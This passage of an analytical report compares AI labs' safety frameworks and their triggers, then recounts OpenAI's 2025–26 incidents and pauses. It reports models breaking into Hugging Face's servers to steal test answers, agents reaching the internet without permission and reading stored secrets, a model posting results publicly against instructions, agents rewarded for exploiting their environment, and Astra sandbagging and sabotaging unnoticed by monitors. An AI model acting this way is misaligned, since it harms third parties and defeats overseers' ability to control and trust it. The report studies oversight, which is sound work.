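| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Loss as forecast, strong early demonstrations | Work on Bing, possibly Microsoft's new investment | Months of outside testing, joint review reportedly bypassed in India | 6.5 to 7.5 months (India: about 18 months) |
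| ChatGPT, 2022 | A million users in five days | Google's staff and laboratories | OpenAI's board not told, faster reviews planned at Google | 5 days for the usage figure, 3 weeks for Google's response |
| Reasoning models, 2023–24 | RLSlow result | Development of o1, amounts unpublished | Preparedness Framework, hidden chain of thought, outside tests | 5 months by leak, 14 months by release |

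## Which signals do the companies' own safety rules respond to?

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The first versions of all three tied testing to effective compute, so a signal from early in training could start a safety process. Later versions dropped the effective-compute numbers. Most of today's rules respond to test results on a fairly capable model, and company leaders judge what the results mean.

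### Rules that counted compute

Anthropic first promised to test for dangerous capabilities each time effective compute rose fourfold. OpenAI's trigger for testing was a rise of more than twofold or a major algorithmic breakthrough, and DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold rise. Anthropic and DeepMind also planned tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools, which use little compute.

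Suppose a lab's new model uses twice the compute of the last model it tested, and the training method is 2.5 times as efficient. Effective compute then rises by

$$2 \times 2.5 = 5$$

The model reaches each multiple of the old model's effective compute at a different point in its training run. If the efficiency gain applies throughout, a run that is a fraction $f$ complete has about $5f$ times the old model's effective compute.

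| First version of the policy | Rise that called for tests | When the example run gets there |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2 times | 40% of the way through |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 80% of the way through |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | Never |

The same model would therefore have needed tests at two companies but not at DeepMind, unless DeepMind's three-month limit had passed. This result also depends on the estimate of the method's efficiency. If the method were really 1.8 times as efficient, the total increase would be 3.6-fold and Anthropic's rule wouldn't apply either.

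An advantage of these rules was that tests became more frequent when progress sped up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it takes 7.6 months to rise fourfold. If progress becomes twice as fast, effective compute grows 81-fold a year (9 × 9), and the fourfold rise takes 3.8 months. With tests on a fixed six-month schedule, the same speedup would increase the growth between tests from threefold to ninefold.

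Their main weakness was that effective compute in pretraining can miss a jump, as it would have with o1. OpenAI gave a similar reason for changing its approach. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, and that the company now releases better models more often. The framework no longer uses the twofold rule. Instead, it calls for automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, and occasional deeper studies to check those tests.

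### Buffers and alert thresholds

A lab that tests its models only at intervals needs to set its warning threshold below the level at which a model would be dangerous, or a model could reach that level between two tests. Anthropic's first policy therefore called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the two levels.

Suppose a model would become dangerous at an effective compute of 100 units. With a sixfold buffer, the alarm goes off at about 16.7. In the worst case, the lab tests a model just below that level, hears no alarm, and tests again after a fourfold rise, at about 67. The alarm now goes off with effective compute still one and a half times short of the danger level. In general, if $B$ is the buffer and $k$ is the rise between tests,

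$$\text{room left at the alarm, in the worst case} = \frac{B}{k}$$

At ninefold growth a year, a factor of 1.5 leaves a little over two months to prepare safeguards. If the true buffer were only threefold, the alarm level would be 33 and the second test could come at 133, when the model was already dangerous. DeepMind tested every sixfold rise, so it would have needed a buffer above six to get any warning in the worst case.

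The size of the buffer is hard to measure. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic found that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. It had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly, but a buffer is most useful when they improve suddenly. It dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024.

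DeepMind has kept its approach but removed the numbers. The company defines "critical capability levels", its version of capability thresholds, and runs early-warning evaluations against them. Each evaluation has an alert threshold, a score that means the model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In its February 2025 framework, DeepMind dropped the sixfold interval and allowed itself to test more often or lower the alert threshold if the pace of progress suggested that the buffer was too small.

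That makes a faster trend a reason to test more, which is rare in these policies. But the policy allows the extra testing without requiring it, and DeepMind decides how large a buffer is adequate. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which one or more of Google's internal councils review. An alert therefore obliges DeepMind to examine the model more closely, but people decide afterwards how strongly to respond.

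### How Anthropic's rules changed

Anthropic has the best-documented history of changes to its safety rules. In its 2024 review, it admitted finishing one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, saying the extra time had allowed better elicitation. The new version kept the fourfold rule but extended the interval from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had forced teams to put speed ahead of thoroughness. It also replaced evaluations fixed in advance with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold.

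According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in early versions of its policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. In May 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

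Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and the version dated July 8, 2026 no longer sets a compute multiple that triggers an evaluation. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

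Anthropic still commits to delaying development, but only under demanding conditions. The commitment applies, for example, if Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay as needed until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it lost its lead. Clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up would be very hard to get while several companies are close together at the frontier.

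The rewrite also added two publishing duties. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has noticed anything unusual. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than every model whose main risks it has already analysed publicly. The policy therefore ties capability more closely to disclosure than before, though less closely to a pause.

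### What each company's rules require

The table shows the rules at five companies. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic published five versions between February and July 2026, so the 2025 texts may not match what every company does now.

| Company and text | What starts evaluation | What starts stronger security | What starts disclosure | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk Report every 3–6 months, or release of a significantly more capable model | Capability thresholds, with plans that Anthropic may revise | The same reports, plus a notice on some internal models | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
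| OpenAI, April 2025, with additions in August 2026 | A deployment that might reach a new threshold | A High or Critical rating | Release of a major model | Company leaders, advised by a safety group |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Regular early-warning tests, then an alert threshold | A critical capability level | A critical level with serious unmitigated risk to the public | Internal councils |
| Meta, February 2025 | Planned assessments, or performance that differs from expectations | A High or Critical risk rating | No set capability level | A leadership team |
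| xAI, August 2025 | Tests of models before deployment | A general standard against theft | An imminent threat of serious harm | Company staff responsible for each risk |

At OpenAI, "High" means that a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by giving meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have security controls in place while it develops the model, and safeguards against misuse before it releases it to the public. "Critical" means that a model creates a new kind of risk, for example because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

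OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different departments, recommends which safeguards to require. Management can reject its advice, and a board committee provides oversight.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document it has for legal purposes, describes tests with a pass mark chosen in advance. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has, so OpenAI also looks at other evidence. The company reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not rule this out. It did so in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra.

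This practice gives early evidence more weight, because a lab can act before the evidence is conclusive. But OpenAI describes it as something it has done out of caution, which is weaker than a promise to do it every time.

The company's August additions are more specific. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Few rules at any of the companies leave so little room for judgment, but this one is triggered by a model's behavior, so a large jump in capability would not trigger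 it if the model behaved well.

Meta's 2025 framework comes closest to naming a capability jump as a trigger. Under the framework, Meta compares a model's performance during development with what it expected from similar models and uses the results to decide on further evaluation. Meta doesn't specify how far performance must exceed expectations, so a team under pressure could call an unexpectedly strong result normal.

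xAI does use numbers, but they describe behaviour. Its models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as weapons, and should lie less than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A new model could be far more capable than the last one without changing either figure.

### When does faster AI research count?

Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. These rules are the most closely connected to staff judgement and internal usage, because a company's own researchers benefit first from such AI.

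Anthropic's threshold can be met in two ways. One is a set of models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, with three conditions:

- The pace is twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without such help.
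- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate further.

Anthropic's example shows how demanding this is. Suppose compute normally triples in a year and methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold rise in effective compute. Twice the rate of progress means two such years in one:

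$$9^2 = 81$$

If compute still only triples, the remaining factor of 27 has to come from better methods, which would need to improve as much in one year as they normally do in three. Doubling progress therefore takes much more than doubling each researcher's output.

Anthropic has changed the definition several times in 2026. In April it clarified that the definition refers to progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Suppose good ideas became so hard to find that the pace of progress would have halved without AI, but AI kept it at its old speed. AI would have doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not have met the threshold.

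The company reasons that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that in this case the trend might just continue. That makes sense for predicting an explosion in capabilities, but the models in the example would be just as able to do research as if progress had visibly doubled, and thieves would have just as much reason to steal them.

Anthropic also used to have a lower threshold, for a model that could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Its staff surveys for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were meant to help determine whether they had reached it. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Its current policy has no such threshold, although Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add earlier and more easily measured thresholds with milder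 consequences.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI then has to meet its High standard for security. OpenAI gives two indicators for the Critical threshold. The leading indicator is an agent that does research better than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is an improvement of one model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is going from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies that this took about 20 weeks in 2024.

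A company moving twice as fast would need ten weeks, so it could meet Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's Critical one. The consequences also differ. OpenAI has promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, while Anthropic plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of how its models behave, and logs of all critical development work, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble.

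DeepMind's safety rules set one level for AI whose use makes AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at a similar cost. The rules don't specify how much faster progress must be to reach the first level, so two people with the same data could reasonably disagree about whether DeepMind had reached it.

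All of these definitions have trouble with timing, because a faster pace of progress is a lagging measure. Anthropic deals with this by letting itself "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast is enough. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company used this option on November 10, when it told investors it had met the threshold based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had published its view that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold.

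This is the clearest case of an early sign meeting a formal trigger, since the models that justify the decision don't exist yet or aren't public. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. A threshold that a forecast can meet helps a company act early, but outsiders can't verify that it has been met unless they see the forecast.

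### Which rules cover models used only inside the company?

A model can speed up research or break into other systems without being released to the public. The first policies focused on releases, and newer ones only partly cover internal use.

Anthropic has the most direct disclosure rule. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed publicly. The rule covers risks from misaligned models and automated research, but not weapons or hacking as such. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports must also cover internal models that meet the same test, including at least any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on unreleased models and another on the review they go through before staff can use them.

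Anthropic's 30-day deadline for giving notice starts when it decides that a model is significantly riskier, rather than when staff first use it. Mythos Preview was available internally for 42 days before Anthropic announced it. If the company had taken two weeks to reach that decision about a model like that, its notice would have been due on day 44, two days after the announcement. The rule would give outsiders much more warning of a model kept internal for six months.

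OpenAI requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal deployment of a model rated High for hacking. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes this attention to internal deployment as a clear improvement on the framework's first version, but points out that hacking is the only category with such a requirement. A model rated High for self-improvement needs tighter security against theft, but no equivalent safeguards against its own misaligned behaviour. This gap is odd because a model that does much of a company's research has plenty of opportunity to interfere with it.

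OpenAI's legal framework covers internal models only in some cases, and only for the risk that they get around human oversight. In September 2025, DeepMind extended its reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its capability levels for AI research. Under Meta's framework, if a model is rated High risk, Meta won't release it and will limit access to a core research team. xAI's numerical limits on model behaviour apply when the company deploys a model.

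### Which links are written down?

The next table matches the early signs of a capability jump with the safety processes they could trigger. "Written" means at least one of the five companies has a rule linking that sign to that process.

| Signal | More evaluation | Tighter security | Disclosure outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss and effective compute | Written in the first policies of three companies, since dropped | Not written | Not written |
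| Early tests | Written at OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta | Written, once a company decides that a model has reached a threshold | Written at Anthropic and DeepMind, after the company's own finding of serious risk |
| Staff judgement | Left to the discretion of managers | Not written | Indirect, as evidence about Anthropic's AI research threshold |
| Internal usage | Written at DeepMind for large-scale deployment of some models | Written at OpenAI for large-scale deployment of models rated High in hacking | Written at Anthropic for fully autonomous research |

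The companies' safety rules no longer include training loss, although it is the first signal a lab gets. OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed using it in shared limits on development, but neither has restored it to its own policy as a reason for more testing.

Companies have rules about how staff use a model, but none that respond to how much more useful staff find it. Staff can usually raise concerns, and Anthropic has a formal channel for reporting violations of its policy. But an employee who thinks a new model is alarmingly good has not seen a violation, so the channel doesn't really cover that concern.

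### Are the rules too loose?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%.

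Even combined, the companies' best practices scored only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which covers thresholds and what happens when a model reaches them. This was the lowest combined score of any area. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified, which is a serious gap in rules meant to catch a capability jump.

Stelling and colleagues also criticise language such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" around major steps like a pause, and note that it is often unclear who has the final say. The scores cover companies' written policies rather than their practice, and predate the 2026 changes at Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies in a young field will also score badly against standards that aviation developed over decades. The ranking is therefore less informative than the gap between 18% and 54%, which shows that many companies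 have left out commitments that a competitor has made.

The study argues that thresholds should include safety margins and that companies should specify safeguards in advance, because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. A rule that starts extra testing only when staff notice a jump has no such margin, and staff can take months to recognise a jump. Tests run regularly or at fixed stages of training don't depend on anybody noticing. METR lists commitments to test during training, before deployment and afterwards among the elements that published policies share.

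The companies' case for flexibility is partly convincing. Anthropic found that tight deadlines led to rushed evaluations and that precise methods can go out of date as research advances. It also considers fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for capabilities that don't exist yet. These are good reasons not to specify every test years ahead, but weaker reasons to drop the conditions that start a test. A rough trigger that goes off too often mainly uses up staff time and computing power, while one that depends on judgement can fail when the people judging are in a hurry to release a model.

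OpenAI has begun to move towards triggers that don't depend on a surprise. On August 18, it announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, however ordinary the model looks. These were early guidelines, and OpenAI was still working on the framework that would turn them into rules.

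## What did warning signs set off at OpenAI in 2025 and 2026?

Twice in 2025, OpenAI told the public that its next models might reach the High level in its Preparedness Framework. In August 2026 it announced that a model called Astra might have reached Critical, the level above. By then it had stopped some training because other models had broken into another company's servers during a test.

### Warnings about biology and hacking

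On June 18, 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were approaching the High level in biology, and set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing, work with outside experts and extra security controls. On July 17, it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for users, and treated it as High in biology.

In December OpenAI published a similar warning about hacking. It was based on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 had solved 27% of them in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November. OpenAI said it would prepare as if each new model might be High. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model it treated that way for hacking.

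Some of the rise probably came from specialisation, because GPT-5 is a general model and OpenAI designed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for long programming tasks. It was still a very large change. The odds of solving an exercise rose by a factor of

$$\frac{0.76/0.24}{0.27/0.73} \approx 8.6$$

Another improvement of the same size would take the score to 96%. The exercises could therefore show that OpenAI's models were approaching High, but they couldn't measure much beyond that.

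In both cases, early evidence led OpenAI to prepare safeguards and tell the public before it treated a model as High. The public got about four weeks' notice for biology and eight for hacking, although the framework did not require any.

### A problem that staff found by using a model

In spring 2026, the evidence came from OpenAI staff. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had announced in May that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem about how many pairs of points can be the same distance apart.

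During limited use inside the company, the model got around restrictions in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. Once, it was told to share its results only on the company's Slack, but it also posted them on GitHub, a public site for code. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. OpenAI then restored limited access, and by July 20 it had seen no serious evasion of the new safeguards in several weeks.

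OpenAI had no capability threshold for this, so it acted on an informal signal, the model's bad behaviour. If the model had been just as good at mathematics but had behaved well, OpenAI would presumably have left it in use. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for pausing access and explaining the problem in detail, but he doesn't accept monitoring as a lasting answer if models keep trying to get round their restrictions and get better at doing so.

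### What happened before the Hugging Face breach?

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and tools, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI had removed the models' guardrails for a hacking test and, without being told to, they broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers.

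The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and an unreleased research model took part in the intrusion. OpenAI calls the research model the main driver and has since deactivated it. OpenAI had rated Sol High for hacking, which led it to add safeguards for normal use, and it now believes the safeguards on customers' versions would have prevented the breach. But the breach happened during a test of how well the models could hack. Such tests require turning off a model's refusals, so the test environment has to contain it.

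OpenAI had also seen warning signs in its agents' behavior. In late May an internal team noticed that some agents were reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to, and that one was using an improvised message board. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about agents using the board to move through the network. The on-call staff investigated and decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The key events of the breach began ten days later.

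Another sign came from a training run in which agents increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their environment when their proper tools failed. Some got a reward for it, which strengthens the habit.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. It does not seem to have restricted the models involved because of any of them. Pachocki gave part of the reason at a briefing in August, as 杨 reports in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*. OpenAI already had monitoring that could detect what a model was trying to do, but it had not applied it to the test because it had underestimated the model being tested. If staff had expected a jump, they would probably have watched the test more closely.

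Outsiders depend on OpenAI for most of this history. At its request, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, wrote a 91-page analysis of the incident. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to cover only July 7 to 13. The warnings in May and June came before that week. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing those warnings even though they don't make it look good.

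The assigned week also left out July 19, when agents broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. In a separate test that day, an internal model from the same family as Astra gained administrator access.

By late July, some safety experts thought the breach showed that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level for hacking, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Their case was reasonable. A model counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. The models had done most of that without having the attack as a goal. The main doubt is whether Hugging Face's servers count as well protected. OpenAI continued to describe Sol as High and calls Astra the first model it has designated Critical, so the research model never received that rating.

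### From the shutdown to the release of Astra

The table lists OpenAI's main decisions over the next six and a half weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| July 20 | Shut down the container service, which gives training runs separate environments for running code | Agents had compromised its research infrastructure |
| July to early August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | The same incident |
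| Night of August 6 | Concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra | Several days of tests and expert assessments |
| August 7 | Told the public and put new restrictions on Astra | That conclusion |
| August 18 | Disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold | Changes to its safety practices |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run | New security and safety requirements in place |
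| September 1 | Designated Astra as Critical | Further tests |
| September 3 | Released it as GPT-6 Astra | Its own judgement that the safeguards were sufficient |

OpenAI told the public about Astra's hacking ability within a day of reaching its conclusion. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, which a White House official described as voluntary in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But it disclosed the two-week training pause only after the pause had ended, 29 days after the shutdown.

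OpenAI restricted Astra 26 days before it established that the model was Critical, and released the model two days after that designation. If it had waited for the designation, the restrictions would have covered only the last two days before the release.

OpenAI might have been able to act even earlier. Researchers were running experiments on Astra-class models by July 20, and by early August OpenAI had published ten mathematical results that it credited to Astra. Each solved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one. People at the company therefore knew that the model was exceptional, at least in mathematics, before the hacking tests prompted any restrictions. The administrator access on July 19 was a more specific sign, and it came 18 days before the conclusion about Astra. OpenAI says Astra itself had no part in the Hugging Face breach, but a closely related model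 had just shown some skill at getting into computer systems.

The public record doesn't show when OpenAI first planned to test Astra's hacking ability, so it isn't clear whether the shutdown delayed the tests. OpenAI may also have had good reasons to wait. It was rebuilding the environments in which it ran such tests, and rushing a dangerous model through a hacking test in July would have been a bad idea.

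### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that information about those flaws had been in Astra's training data, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on this version while writing far less text. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

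In addition to running benchmarks, OpenAI had experts test Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. The benchmark results were weak evidence that Astra had reached the threshold, because they involved known flaws and the threshold concerns unknown ones. A perfect score also doesn't show how much further a model could go. In the expert tests, Astra found new flaws in both the browser and the operating system and turned them into working attacks, which is much closer to what the threshold describes. These tests take longer than benchmarks, which helps explain why OpenAI could issue a warning after a few days of testing but needed most of August to confirm it.

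Before the release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with hacking. In a test that used tricks to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. That is a big improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is

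$$1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 59\%$$

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers that look for misuse. Still, the calculation shows why it didn't rely on refusals alone. At launch, OpenAI gave full access to Astra's hacking abilities only to a small group that included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

OpenAI also checked whether Astra would behave as the models in the Hugging Face incident had. It gave models the hardest tasks from that hacking test, along with opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried.

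That is encouraging, although OpenAI designed the test around a known failure and had since trained the model to respect restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports, less encouragingly, that Astra has more control than Sol over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected.

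This makes another safety result harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but if the monitors relied on the model's written reasoning, some of the difference could come from the monitors missing more of Astra's misbehaviour. The result with the hacking tasks is less affected, because it counts attempts to reach particular targets.

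### Which measures came from the incident, and which from the tests?

The Hugging Face incident led to broader measures. OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could restart. It required stronger isolation for any work that runs model-written code. The automated monitoring it introduced for Sol and stronger models uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it covers.

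After the tests, OpenAI took measures that applied mainly to Astra. It moved the model into its most secure environments, paused whatever could not yet meet the new standard, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. A written threshold triggered these measures, and they followed within a day, so this formal trigger worked largely as intended.

It worked well partly because the breach had already led OpenAI to spend more than two weeks isolating its research environments better and expanding its monitoring before the test results came in. Without the breach, OpenAI would have had to start that work in August, and Astra would probably have spent longer either on hold or in a less secure environment.

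Altman gave reporters a third cause, according to 杨's article. He said the slowdown followed a series of research observations rather than a single event. AI abilities were improving faster than researchers had expected, he said, and several results showed some degree of misalignment (a model pursuing something other than what its developers intended). If that's right, an informal signal of a capability jump helped slow OpenAI's training, which would be unusual.

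The timing of the July shutdown doesn't support Altman's account very well. OpenAI acted the day after agents broke into its own systems, and there is no sign that it was about to stop training anyway. His account better fits the delay of the large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra. OpenAI held that run back for more than three weeks after the two-week pause ended, while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about how the models behaved. Worry about what a stronger model might do is a good explanation for that delay.

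### Where did the computing power go?

OpenAI published figures on how the August 7 restrictions affected its reinforcement learning. In the week after August 7, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

OpenAI did not publish the totals, but these percentages are enough to work out the shares. Call Astra-class work's share before the restrictions $A$. The rise in other work equals 85% of the fall in Astra-class work, so

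$$0.172\,(1-A) = 0.85 \times 0.592\,A$$

which gives $A \approx 0.255$. The table sets the total before the restrictions at 100.

| Computing power | Before August 7 | The following week |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

Astra-class work fell from about a quarter of total computing power to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concludes that the computing power was moved to other work rather than left unused. OpenAI doesn't dispute this, and thinks researchers partly switched to experiments on other models. It argues that people who want to regulate the pace of AI should consider where computing power will go when one use of it is restricted.

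OpenAI wanted to keep a model with dangerous hacking abilities out of insecure environments, and cutting its use there by more than half in a week is a good result by that standard. The restrictions probably did much less to slow AI progress, because researchers can learn a lot from experiments on weaker models and later apply it to Astra's successors.

The figures cover one week and only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed. The starting point was also unusual, because between July 20 and August 6 most of the computing power for Astra-class experiments went to runs that tested new security and safety measures. Some of those runs may have ended on their own, so the restrictions may not explain the whole 59.2%.

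The July shutdown, by contrast, temporarily reduced the total instead of mainly moving work from one model to others.

### A second pause in September

OpenAI stopped training again less than a month after Astra's release. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) connects the pause to several incidents from the summer in which OpenAI agents searching federal websites went beyond their instructions. The agents don't appear to have disclosed any private information. OpenAI announced on September 25 that it was reviewing these incidents, and news of the pause followed within hours. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) gives a more direct cause. In September, one of OpenAI's research models had used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

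The dates favor Reuters' explanation. Training resumed on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), so it must have stopped around September 20, about five days before the announcement about government websites. Unlike the July pause, this one became public while it was still going on. News of the restart took about three weeks to appear.

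A research model again reached the internet without permission, two months after OpenAI began to rebuild its defences. This time the consequences seem to have been minor and OpenAI reacted much faster, so the new monitoring may have helped. But both training pauses began after something had gone wrong. OpenAI has never stopped training across several models because of a capability test score or a drop in training loss, although the tests of Astra did lead it to pause work on that model.

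### Did the safety process work?

OpenAI presents the Astra case as an example of its framework working as intended, and compares it with the 2025 biology warning. It also admits the framework was too narrow, since some of the new protections go beyond what it required. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman describes the slowdown as keeping a promise to act if capabilities outpaced safety. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls it the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

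In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins described OpenAI's July announcement of the breach as publicity first and an apology second. The Center for AI Safety has a more basic objection. It expects that making computer systems secure enough to contain advanced AI will take years, while AI's abilities are improving much faster, so there may be many more escapes unless developers deliberately slow down. The September incident somewhat supports that view, and OpenAI itself expects to pause training again.

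In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, 刘 (2026) reports that some online sceptics called the August announcement marketing, while others suspected that OpenAI was using safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. Investors were already disappointed with OpenAI's growth, and its operating loss had reportedly risen to $12.3 billion in the second quarter.

Bad training results probably don't explain Astra's delay, since the model was much stronger than Sol when it came out a few weeks later. Marketing doesn't explain much either. OpenAI was losing money and falling behind Anthropic in revenue, so it had good reason not to delay its best product, and it kept quiet about the two-week pause until it was over. Bad results are harder to rule out for the large run that OpenAI held until August 28, because that run was for later models and outsiders don't know how it was going.

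Liu also describes a simpler complaint, that people outside OpenAI can't check whether the security work was good enough to justify restarting. For instance, anyone who wants to know why OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 has to rely on its statement that the new requirements were in place. OpenAI could ask METR and Redwood Research to examine that decision as closely as they examined one week in July.

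## What did warning signs set off at Anthropic and Google DeepMind?

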